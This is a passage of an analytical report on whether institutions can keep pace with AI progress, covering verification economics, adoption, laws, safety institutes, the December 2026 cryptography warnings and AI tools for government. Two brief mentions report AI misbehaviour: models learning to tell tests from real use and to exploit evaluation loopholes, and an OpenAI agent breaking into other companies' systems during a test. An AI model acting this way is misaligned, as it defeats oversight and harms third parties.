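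Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, come closest to deriving a widening gap mathematically. For each task in the economy, they compare the cost of having AI do it with the cost of having a person check the result. The cost of using AI falls as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost of checking is

expert's wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ expert's experience.

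Experience reduces the cost of checking work because an experienced person can often anticipate how it will turn out. Suppose an expert earns $100 an hour and has an experience score of 5. Checking software whose faults appear within 10 hours costs $200, while checking a contract whose faults appear after 2,000 working hours costs $40,000. A firm willing to spend $1,000 on checking can verify the software but not the contract, even if AI can write either for a few dollars.

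The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks that AI can do for less than a human wage, minus the share that people can afford to check. If AI can do 70% of tasks this cheaply and people can afford to check 50%, the gap is 20 percentage points. The share of dangerous tasks, which AI can do cheaply but people can't afford to check, may be larger than the gap because AI may be unable to do some of the tasks that people can check. In this example, if only 40% of all tasks are both cheap for AI to do and affordable to check, the dangerous share is 30%.

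Catalini and colleagues prove that, as computing power grows without limit, the share of tasks AI can do cheaply approaches 100%, while limited human experience constrains the share people can check. The result about AI follows almost immediately from their definitions, because they divide each task's difficulty by computing power. The result about people applies "holding institutions fixed", and they also assume that experience accumulates only through work and practice and fades over time.

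In this model, once AI can do everything cheaply, the gap can widen further only if people get worse at checking its work. Catalini and colleagues expect this to happen, because AI is taking over the entry-level work in which experts learn. They cite research that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. An agency that had AI write all its first drafts could likewise run short of people who can tell a good draft from a bad one.

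Using AI to check AI could shrink the gap, but Catalini and colleagues include a large penalty for it in their model because they expect the checker to share the blind spots of the system it checks. They assume this penalty without estimating it. They also describe other ways to shrink the gap: tools that make AI's behavior easier to inspect would reveal mistakes sooner, simulated practice could replace lost experience, and liability and insurance could make firms willing to spend more on checking.

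Governments can promote all of these, and some would require new laws. The proof therefore holds governance fixed, when the dispute is over whether governance will adapt. It is a good account of what happens if governance fails to adapt, but only weak evidence that it will fail. The same is true of the other two papers, which either assume that institutions are slow or predict it from past experience.

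### Why governance might keep up

Developers sell general-purpose models to everyone, so a ministry can summarize evidence, compare drafts or find loopholes with the same AI that a software company uses. It benefits from each new model without paying for the research. Under Premise 1, AI improves more slowly at this work than at programming, but it still improves.

Officials seem willing to use the tools. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The AI Futures Project, best known for predicting very rapid AI progress, also suggests that AI could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape, which would take some time off the 18 months in the example above. But it imagines the AI laboratories using AI this way. If they removed the procedures that slow them down, decisions would come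 faster and governance capacity might still fall.

The other half of premise 4, that the need for governance grows with capability, is also open to doubt. For example, a better score on a mathematics benchmark doesn't by itself require a new law.

The quality of an institution also matters, and a well-designed regulator can apparently handle a good deal of technical progress. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compares several systems of AI oversight on six kinds of strain. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) showed strain on only one, while oversight of the AI tools used in criminal sentencing showed strain on three, even though the FDA regulates more complex technology. The paper attributes the FDA's result to its legal authority, its power to recall products and its decades of experience, and the problems in sentencing to fragmented oversight.

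This is encouraging, but the sample is tiny, and the paper makes the claim only for the range of capabilities seen so far. It also identifies where some successful designs might stop working. For example, international nuclear inspectors can look for physical evidence, but an AI system's cognitive abilities leave nothing equivalent to inspect.

The need for governance can also grow faster than the abilities of the best models. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a given AI workload falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Even if laboratories stopped making better models, many more people could do what only a few companies can do now, and some of them would need oversight.

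### Does slow adoption give institutions time?

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case against the idea that the need for governance grows with AI capability. In their original essay, published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that benefits and risks come mainly from deploying AI, not from inventing new methods, so their case holds however fast AI research becomes. They expect the large economic and social effects to take decades.

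Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity as their historical model. Nearly 40 years passed after Edison's first central power station before electric motors noticeably raised productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganize their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor found a similar delay when they examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior to make decisions about them, such as estimating the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Caution was often justified. A widely used tool for detecting sepsis had seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because it used antibiotic prescriptions as a sign of sepsis.

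They also distinguish using AI from relying on it. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In a later example reported by O'Reilly, Narayanan says that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users had been using OpenAI's reasoning models on a given day. He doesn't expect self-improving AI to be an exception to this pattern.

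More recent figures are mixed. Anthropic (2025) reports that the share of American employees using AI at work rose from 20% to 40% in two years. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that such evidence is consistent either with slow adoption or with an early period of reorganization, after which productivity will rise quickly. Those who expect rapid adoption also argue that history is a poor guide to AI that can solve its own deployment problems.

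The AI Futures Project's main reply is that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions, even though hospitals may have been slow to buy prediction software. The group worries most about adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Laboratories face few rules that slow them down and know better than anyone how to use their own products.

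Which adopters matter depends on the problem. AI's effect on jobs depends on what ordinary employers do, so slow adoption gives labor ministries and schools time to respond. But an AI-assisted cyberattack becomes a danger as soon as one capable group wants to carry it out. Narayanan and Kapoor now draw much the same distinction in a May 2026 essay in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, where they write that an attacker doesn't have to go through slow organizational adoption to cause harm.

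Some harms occur before deployment. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into other companies' systems during a test, before any customer had adopted it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that risks come mainly from deployment, unless a laboratory's own use of its models counts as deployment. In that case, deployment can be very fast.

Using slow adoption to show that institutions have time is also partly circular. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute part of the slowness in high-risk fields to regulation, such as the Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices. When a product needs permission before it can be sold, a slow regulator delays the product too, possibly holding back useful inventions, but without that requirement the regulator falls behind. Earlier governance therefore created much of the time that slow adoption provides, and that time would disappear if lawmakers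 concluded that such rules were unnecessary. A law that let developers release a model whenever the government missed its review deadline, as the American AI Security Act would, would allow governance to fall behind again because slow reviews would no longer delay releases.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the economy but not of the risks. By their account, he thinks AI can develop dangerous abilities that its makers didn't expect, which justifies extraordinary measures such as restricting what companies may release. They answer that such restrictions are brittle, because rivals can match the best models within months, and that governments should strengthen society's defenses instead. They add that this requires better ordinary policymaking, which "sclerosis in the federal government" impedes. So for deliberate misuse, even the leading critics of the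 rapid-change view rely on governance capacity that they think the United States lacks.

Governments can also affect the need for governance directly by slowing AI down. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition got at least 20 American data center projects canceled in the first three months of 2026. Residents didn't have to understand AI models to object, and stopping something usually takes much less capacity than steering it. Institutions that have fallen too far behind to write good rules may therefore still be able to block construction, though this would hold back useful AI along with the dangerous kind. In the growth model, slowing the growth of need from 100% to 50% a year, with capacity still growing at 20%, would leave the share of needs met after three years at 51% of its starting level, rather than 22%. Doubling the growth rate of capacity instead would leave it at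 only 34%.

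## Are institutions keeping up, and have AI tools helped them?

The growth rates in that model are invented because nobody publishes real ones, but there are records of dates, budgets and responses to particular problems. On dates, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

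### How long the laws took

The European Union's AI Act took over three years to pass, as Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* points out. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added some during the negotiations, and ChatGPT appeared before they had finished. The Act entered into force in August 2024. METR's estimates of the length of task that a leading model could complete rose from minutes to hours in slightly less time than the Act took to pass.

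The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

| Law | First proposed | Became law | Main duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021, without these rules | 2024 | August 2025 |
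| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | April 2021 | 2024 | August 2026 as passed, or as late as December 2027 under the Commission's proposal |
| California's SB 53 | Early 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| Leading US federal bills on frontier AI | 2026 | Not law as of December 4, 2026 | |

California's SB 53 shows that a legislature can act within a year, but legislators moved that fast partly by requiring less of developers. The governor had vetoed a stronger bill by the same sponsor in 2024, and SB 53 mostly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

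The federal bills are still recent by the standards of Congress. The Great American AI Act appeared as a discussion draft in June 2026, and drafts ordinarily spend half a year in committee. But AI can advance considerably in that time. Between March and October, OpenAI's agents doubled the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks they completed unaided.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may be ineffective or harmful and late ones leave people exposed. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma of control. The Centre for Future Generations thinks that Europe was too slow to pass the AI Act, but also that the Act may be premature and tie institutions to a path that AI doesn't follow. Both can be true if a law is hard to amend, because it will then be late for the problems that arose during drafting and badly suited to those that arise afterward. The group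 also notes that defense, labor market disruption and concentration of power mostly fall outside the Act.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought it was too early to assess in detail whether the new laws in the EU, South Korea and California were working. Most risk management was still voluntary. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, an increase in activity, but few outsiders had checked whether companies followed them. A study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept some much better than others.

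### What governments can test

Governments have built some technical capacity from almost nothing. Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023. By the end of 2025 it had an annual budget of roughly £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, and had tested over 30 advanced models. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has had much less money. Congress allotted its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024. The two institutes jointly tested a Claude model and OpenAI's o1 before release late that year, and the American center later published evaluations of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's.

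These figures show growth, but the work has grown too. Bengio and colleagues report that the cost of developing a leading model has risen about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. An institute's budget doesn't have to rise that fast, since testing a model costs far less than training one. A more serious problem is that each test is now more likely to miss a dangerous ability, because models have become better at telling a test from real use and at exploiting loopholes in evaluations. If an institute tested twice as many models but each test was half as likely to expose a dangerous ability, it would find no more dangerous abilities than before.

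Leading companies also have internal systems that are more capable than anything they sell. Outside testers can examine these systems only if the company allows it or the law requires it, so a bigger staff or budget would not give them access.

Broader measures have a similar weakness. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) discusses the OECD.AI Index, which compares how countries carry out the AI recommendations of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The index combines indicators of research, infrastructure, governance, accessibility and the policy environment. The OECD acknowledges that comparable data are scarce and that what it measures changes quickly, and Xavier warns against mistaking such indicators for the quality of governance. The index also measures only capacity, not the need for it, so it can't show whether the gap between the two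 is growing.

### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

Good measures are lacking, so one alternative is to look at what governments do when AI creates a problem for them. AI progress in mathematics created such a problem in December 2026.

Much of the internet's security depends on *public-key cryptography*, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. It relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. Researchers have known since the 1990s that a large enough quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum physics to calculate, could solve some of them. *Post-quantum cryptography* relies on other problems that should be too hard for both kinds of computer, and governments had been asking organizations to switch to it.

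On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of the country's most sensitive systems to speed up the switch, citing recent discoveries by leading AI companies. In a second statement that day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said that advances in AI did not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the government's guidance that evening, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*.

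Other governments followed on Thursday. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in current use. The European Commission said it shared the NSA's concerns.

OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on Saturday that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, so they had always been there. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

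Some coverage confused these weaknesses with a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards, which Anthropic had described in papers published on November 30. An independent panel of cryptographers judged that the attack fell far short of breaking either standard. Vadim Lyubashevsky, an IBM cryptographer who helped write the panel's assessment, told ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, would not be nearly enough. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* presents the NSA's warning as following Anthropic's disclosure. The warning did come later, but Whitehouse and the two companies all said that the discoveries behind it were different.

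The episode fits premise 4 closely. Two laboratories had built systems that could find the flaws, and others might soon do the same. That was enough to give governments more to do, whether or not any hospital or bank adopted the new models.

### A fast warning and a slow repair

It is impossible to calculate how fast the US government responded, because the companies won't say when they told it. American, British and European officials all spoke within about two days of each other, and they agreed on what organizations should do.

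They could agree so quickly because they had already prepared for a different threat, quantum computers. The NSA (2022) had published its requirements for quantum-resistant algorithms four years earlier. In March 2025, NCSC's *Cyber chiefs unveil new roadmap for post-quantum cryptography migration* set British targets for planning by 2028, the most urgent upgrades by 2031 and everything else by 2035. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), that gives federal agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on secret keys and until the end of 2031 to change their digital signatures. The law firm Skadden (2026) notes that the earlier target was 2035.

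The December discoveries therefore gave officials a new reason to do what they had already decided to do. Whitehouse said that even if this discovery was unexpected, it was broadly among the scenarios the NCSC had considered.

Several other conditions helped. Experts can check a mathematical weakness, so nobody spent months arguing about whether it was real. The NSA already had authority over national security systems and needed no new law. The companies that run much of the internet wanted the same outcome as the government, if only because their customers would blame them for a breach. The two laboratories that found the flaws chose to report them, which a criminal group or hostile state would not have done.

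The repair is much slower, and here the companies have moved faster than the governments:

| Who | Target before the discoveries | Target in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies, most important systems | End of 2030 for keys, end of 2031 for signatures | No new date announced, though the NSA urged immediate acceleration |
| British organizations | 2031 for the highest priorities, 2035 for the rest | The same, under review |
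| Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic | 2029 | 2027, with most critical systems by the end of March |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Several years away | First half of 2027, with critical systems earlier |

The federal timetable also includes a pilot at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that writes the new standards. The pilot had until December 19, 2026 to start and has until the end of 2027 to finish. If all goes to plan, OpenAI and Anthropic will have switched their systems before the government's pilot is over.

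The comparison is somewhat unfair to governments. A company can order its engineers to change its software, but a government has to get thousands of organizations to change theirs, and some have equipment that nobody has worked on in years. In LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*, Whitehouse compares the job to fixing the Y2K bug and asks people to imagine having to work on every piece of software that communicates over the internet.

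Parts of the move to post-quantum cryptography are quick. Around 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, mostly because providers updated their products. Some of the changes in the NSA's advice, described in iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*, often need only new server settings. But chips that check whether a device's software is genuine are so hard to update that some organizations will have to replace the hardware, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Better AI might help engineers find every place where an organization uses the old algorithms, but organizations will still have to buy and install the new equipment.

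Delay is harmful even if no attack works before the deadline, because spies can store encrypted data now and read it later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expresses this as an inequality. Some secrets will leak if *x* + *y* > *z*, where *x* is how many years a secret has to last, *y* is how many years the switch to new encryption takes, and *z* is how many years away a practical attack is. A ministry whose messages must stay secret for ten years and which takes four years to switch is safe only if nobody can break the old encryption for the next 14 years. Finishing in one year would reduce that to 11.

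Whether the official targets are soon enough therefore depends on *z*, and the people who know most about *z* aren't sharing what they know. Whitehouse called the British timetable "sufficient". The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, called it too long, as quoted in LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*. Voters can't tell who is right while the details stay secret, but publishing them would help attackers.

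In the one reported disagreement between the government and the laboratories, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their research on cryptography, according to a New York Times report cited in AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The NSA did not immediately comment. The companies seem to be carrying on, and they argued in a statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They may well be right. But if the report is accurate, the government had the most influence when it asked companies to do what they already wanted to do.

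Leaving the findings solely with the companies that made them is also risky. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that hackers have recently broken into AI companies and might steal new attack methods from them. OpenAI and Anthropic say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security.

Whether institutions could act this fast on other problems depends on how many of the same conditions hold. Ordinary software flaws are a close match, because a working attack proves that the flaw exists and a patch fixes it. Requiring outside tests of AI models is a much worse fit, since experts disagree about which tests are good enough, companies disagree about whether to have them at all, and Congress has to pass a law. AI's effect on entry-level jobs is an even worse fit. Economists may need years to establish how large the effect is, and no ministry has a finished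 policy ready to adopt once they do.

This suggests that governments can prepare for sudden advances in AI by doing the slow work early. Governments had spent years choosing standards and setting dates, and that work was still useful when the danger came from an unexpected direction. This is a reason to doubt that capacity must always grow as fast as need. But such preparation helps only with dangers that somebody has at least roughly foreseen, and the new standards could themselves be weak. Lyubashevsky recommends that organizations make their algorithms easy to replace, much as Collingridge advised societies to keep their technical choices reversible.

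### Time saved in government offices

AI tools might also help officials do this slow work faster. In the largest trial so far, about 20,000 civil servants in Britain used Microsoft's Copilot assistant in the last three months of 2024 and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. In a smaller pilot in Pennsylvania, 175 state employees reported saving 95 minutes on days when they used ChatGPT.

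In both cases the users estimated the savings themselves, and people are not very good at judging how long a task would otherwise have taken. If the British figure is right, saving 26 minutes in a 7.4-hour working day lets a department do about 6% more work. That is worth the price of a software license, but it raises capacity once rather than making it grow faster. If the need for governance doubled every year, as in the model above, it would outgrow the gain in about a month.

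The extra work may not appear at all. Britain's Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 Copilot licenses during the same months and observed some of its staff doing set tasks. Users wrote reports and summaries faster and better than colleagues without the tool. They made slides faster but worse, and analyzed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made it more productive. The models have improved enormously since then, so the spreadsheet result probably says little about current tools. The difficulty of turning saved time into finished work is less likely to have gone away, because it depends on how an office is organized. Xavier makes the same point, citing research on digital government that suggests AI brings benefits only when public bodies also change their routines and structures.

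Spy agencies had a similar experience, at least early on. According to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*, every American intelligence agency was using language models by mid-2025, and a British source said that everyone in the country's intelligence community had access to one cleared for top-secret work. Yet OpenAI's head of national security partnerships thought adoption was too slow. Many agencies insisted on building their own software around the models, which often left them with versions far behind the public ones. This evidence doesn't show whether the agencies' analysis improved.

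The British government built a tool called Consult to analyze public consultations. The tool proposes a list of themes based on the responses, officials edit the list, and the tool then labels each response with the themes it mentions. The Scottish government first used it on a consultation about cosmetic procedures, which drew more than 2,000 responses. When officials checked the labels, the tool's F1 score was 0.76. This score is 1 when the tool's labels exactly match a reviewer's, and it falls when the tool misses themes or adds wrong ones. The government said that the disagreements hardly affected which themes ranked highest.

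Consult later sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. The sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results. At three minutes per response, a person would have needed 2,500 hours. AI does this task well, as expected for one near the top of the earlier list of what can be checked.

But reading responses is only one part of a consultation so, as in the bottleneck calculation, even reading them a hundred times faster may bring the final rule forward by only a few weeks. Departments may also receive far more responses now that anybody can have AI write one.

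### Better decisions

Time savings don't show whether officials decide more wisely. Researchers have run very few trials to measure the quality of decisions, for the same reasons that policy is hard to check.

The effect of AI tools is easiest to check in forecasting. In a 2024 experiment, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues had 991 people make forecasts with help from a language model. Those who could consult one of two advanced assistants were between 24% and 28% more accurate than a control group with a weaker model that offered no forecasts. The researchers had told one advanced assistant to follow good forecasting practice and the other to be overconfident and neglect historical frequencies, yet the two helped about equally. Perhaps people benefit simply from discussing a question, or perhaps they ignored the worst of the advice.

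The participants were members of the public who had no decision to make. Britain has run Cosmic Bazaar, an internal forecasting platform for officials, since 2020, but it was built around human forecasters. AI forecasts are now cheap and fairly accurate, but no published trial seems to have tested whether officials who see them choose better policies.

The effect could even be negative. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that reliance on AI can weaken critical thinking and encourage *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. An official who now reads a one-page summary instead of 40 pages of evidence saves an afternoon, but may no longer notice when the summary leaves out the most important objection.

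### Reaching agreement

A third kind of tool aims at the slowest part of governing, which is getting people to agree. The best-known is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in the journal *Science* in 2024. It works in rounds:

1. About five people each write down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
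2. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common view.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions to select the best ones.
4. The participants rank the selected statements and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system produces revised statements in the same way, and the participants choose among them.

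More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. Participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and found them clearer and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process. A virtual citizens' assembly whose members resembled the British population produced similar results.

These results are good but have important limits. The human mediators were other participants, not trained professionals, so 56% is a modest win over amateurs. The system also doesn't check facts. If all five people believe something false about crime rates, it will help them agree on a statement based on that mistake.

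As the earlier example of the mediator suggests, training the system on endorsement might favor vague statements over useful ones. Developers chose endorsement because they can measure how many people endorse a statement, but not whether it is wise or fair. The researchers did check whether the system pleased the majority and ignored everyone else, and found that successful statements made room for dissenting views.

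The participants also had little reason to bargain, because they were strangers giving honest opinions on questions they would not decide. A lobbyist who knew how the system worked could exaggerate a position in step 1 to pull the final statement closer to it, and a legislator who liked the statement would still have to defend it to voters who had not taken part.

Later projects have tried AI in real communities, usually under less controlled conditions. In early 2025, local leaders around Bowling Green, a Kentucky city of about 75,000 people, asked residents what they wanted for the area's future. Nearly 8,000 people proposed ideas and voted on one another's, casting more than a million votes on about 4,000 ideas. AI tools from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, sorted and summarized the results. Well over half of the ideas won support from at least 80% of those who voted on them.

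That is far more people than would attend a town meeting. But the participants were self-selected, and the project found agreement that already existed, whereas the Habermas Machine tried to create it. Some of that agreement was probably easy to find, since few residents oppose better restaurants. A harder test would be for officials to use such a process to settle a question that divides residents, such as who should pay for a new road.

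| Trial | Time saved | Quality of decisions | Agreement or participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot across the British government | 26 minutes a day, by users' own estimates | Not measured | Not measured |
| Copilot at the Department for Business and Trade | Some, depending on the task | Only the quality of documents, with mixed results | Not measured |
| Consult, water review | Large, on one step | Not measured | Lets officials handle more responses |
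| AI forecasting assistants | Not measured | Forecasts were 24–28% more accurate | Not measured |
| Habermas Machine | Not measured | Not measured | Agreement rose by about eight points |
| Bowling Green | Not measured | Not measured | Nearly 8,000 people took part |

None of these trials followed a government decision from start to finish with a comparison group. A local planning office could run such a trial fairly cheaply. It could randomly assign several hundred disputed applications, half to teams with an AI mediator and forecasts and half to teams without, then record how long each decision took, how many of the parties accepted it, and whether it was overturned on appeal. Appeals are an imperfect measure of decision quality, but the trial would produce results within a year or two and would measure governance capacity better than another survey of time saved.

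## How would funding for reasoning and coordination tools narrow the gap?

A trial like that would need funding, and so would the tools it tested. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt make a detailed case for such funding. They want people who work on existential risks, dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, to speed up particular uses of AI instead of waiting for companies to develop them.

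Two kinds of tool matter most for governance. *AI for epistemics* means tools that help people find out what is true, such as forecasters, fact-checkers and argument analyzers. Coordination tools help people bargain, reach agreements and verify that others keep them. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also want to automate work on specific dangers, such as AI safety research and detecting new pandemics, but this would mostly reduce the need for governance rather than add to its capacity.

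### Small changes in timing

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think extra funding could get some tools built sooner, because markets leave gaps and take time to fill them. The gain might be many months or even years for tools that few customers would pay for or that few people have imagined, but only weeks or a few months for the most profitable or fashionable ones. They doubt that a funder could bring an important tool forward by decades, since companies will usually build a valuable tool soon after it becomes possible.

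Proponents of this funding argue that getting these tools a few months earlier could change the order in which capabilities arrive. Suppose that AI able to find flaws in a country's power grid arrives in month 12, and AI able to help officials organize the repairs arrives in month 15. The grid is exposed for three months. Funding that brings the repair tool forward by two months cuts the exposure to one month, and funding that brings it forward by four months prevents it.

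A head start is also worth more when AI progress is faster. If the need for governance doubles every year, it grows by about 19% while an agency waits three months for a tool. If it doubles every three months, the agency faces twice the original need by the time the tool arrives.

However, a one-time speed-up, like the time civil servants saved with Copilot, makes the gap smaller but doesn't stop it from widening afterwards. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) accept that large, lasting boosts are hard to achieve. A funder may replace money that investors would have spent, or pay for work that automation will soon make almost free. The work may also stop being useful when the underlying AI changes, as older translation software did when deep learning arrived.

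The appendices give two reasons to invest anyway. The speed-up may come at a crucial time, in which case it matters little that it fades later. Or it may compound for a while, for example if early adopters of a tool produce data that improve the next version. Only a compounding speed-up would raise the growth rate of governance capacity, and nobody has measured how often speed-ups compound.

### Four ways to speed up a tool

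A funder can start with training data. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest collecting mistakes that people have identified in past decisions, to train AI that warns officials about serious ones. A good scoring method may be more useful than a dataset, because a model can train against it many times, much as the program AlphaGo learned Go by playing against itself. Developers can also compete for the best score. A prize for the best benchmark of negotiation skill might therefore achieve more than paying for transcripts of negotiations.

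Funding these tools directly addresses premise 2 because it makes more governance work checkable. However, a model may still learn to score well without getting better at the task.

Funders can also pay for *scaffolding*, the software that developers build around a model to help it with a particular task. A forecasting scaffold, for example, might search the news and average several models' answers. Scaffolds can be very cheap, as the winner of this summer's Metaculus Cup showed. The next generation of models often makes a scaffold unnecessary, but Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think one can still be worth building if it helps during a critical period.

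Some tools are held back mainly by problems unrelated to AI, such as a poor interface, users' worries about confidentiality, or distrust of the brand. Funders can pay for better design and privacy protection, or help institutions prepare to adopt a tool as soon as it works. Institutions can lose a lot of time at the adoption stage, as the American spy agencies that ended up with outdated models did.

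The remaining option is to influence how companies divide up their computing power, which will increasingly determine which tools improve as AI takes over more research. Suppose a company can run 10,000 AI researchers and assigns 1% of them to negotiation tools. Raising that to 3% would triple the effort on those tools, from 100 AI researchers to 300, while reducing everything else by only about 2%. Progress might not triple, but a charity would struggle to hire 200 people for the same purpose, and persuading one executive could cost it much less.

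### Acting without agreement

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt stress that a funder acting alone can usually speed up a useful tool, while delaying a dangerous one may require wide agreement. As they write in the appendices, "If anyone makes the breakthrough, the breakthrough is made." If one developer gives up a profitable but risky project, another can take it over. Speeding up useful tools also meets less opposition, since hardly anyone objects to better forecasts.

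The canceled American data centers show that local groups can sometimes stop a project without wide agreement. But a company can move a data center to another state, whereas people don't have to defend a useful tool in every state to keep it.

The argument is stronger for building tools than for using them. One charity can develop software that monitors compliance with an AI treaty, but the software is useless unless the governments involved agree to be monitored. A forecasting tool needs only one official willing to use it. So the coordination tools that could help most with the slowest steps in governing also need the most agreement before they are useful.

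Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt thought that about 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on reasoning and coordination tools in 2025, and that the right share could later exceed half. They based these figures on judgment rather than calculation. One of their reasons is that many people can build tools in parallel, while people who go into politics often compete for influence over the same few decisions.

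### A forecasting tool

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describe "ambient superforecasting", which would make a good forecast as easy to get as the results of a web search. If an official asked how good British AI will be in two years, the system would work roughly as follows:

1. It turns the vague question into several precise ones, such as whether a British company will have one of the ten best models on a particular benchmark.
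2. For each precise question, a specialized model looks up how often similar things have happened, searches for current evidence and estimates a probability.
3. The system summarizes the results and explains how the precise questions may differ from what the official had in mind.
4. It warns the official if its record on such questions is weak.

AI has improved rapidly at step 2, as the forecasting tournaments show. Steps 1 and 4 may now matter more. A perfect forecast of a benchmark ranking would mislead an official who wanted to know whether British hospitals could rely on domestic AI. Forethought also notes that models often fail to recognize when a question is unlike any they have handled well before, and that some of the most important questions are of this kind.

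A companion design would explore what might happen under different policies. AI models would play the main actors in an imagined future, another model would act as "game master" and decide the results of their choices, and the system would run the story hundreds of times. This could help officials notice possibilities they had missed. But if the game master wrongly had companies always obey regulators, every run would contain the same error, and agreement between runs would not be evidence that the result was right. Forethought suggests testing the method on historical cases, though it accepts that no available check fully shows whether the stories are realistic.

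### A fact-checking tool

On the social network X, users can attach a note to a misleading post, and X displays the note if people across the political spectrum find it helpful. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes extending these "community notes" to the whole internet. One AI system would write the notes. Another would predict whether a broad range of readers would find each note helpful, so that a good note could appear before a false claim had spread. Readers' ratings would then show whether the prediction was right.

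Forethought estimates that checking a short post and writing any necessary note would take about 1,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models process) and cost between 1 and 10 cents, or at most a thousandth of a cent per reader for a post with 10,000 readers. Checking everything that one person reads would be much more expensive. A more thorough tool that flagged misleading rhetoric might make five 1,000-token requests to a model for every sentence. At 600 sentences an hour, that is 3 million tokens an hour, which would have cost between $1 and hundreds of dollars at 2025 prices. The tool would therefore make sense for a bill that a whole legislature has to read, but not for a private email.

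Readers' approval is only a proxy for accuracy. The system won't show an accurate correction if half the readers dislike it, and this may happen most often on the issues that legislators disagree about.

A related design would score public figures on whether their factual claims matched the original sources, their predictions came true and they kept their promises. Forethought estimates that this would cost from cents to hundreds of dollars per person. A legislative committee could then check how often a lobbyist's past warnings about regulation were correct. Forethought expects the technology to be easier than the social problems, which include lawsuits from people with low scores and rival tools meant to discredit the ratings.

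### A negotiation tool

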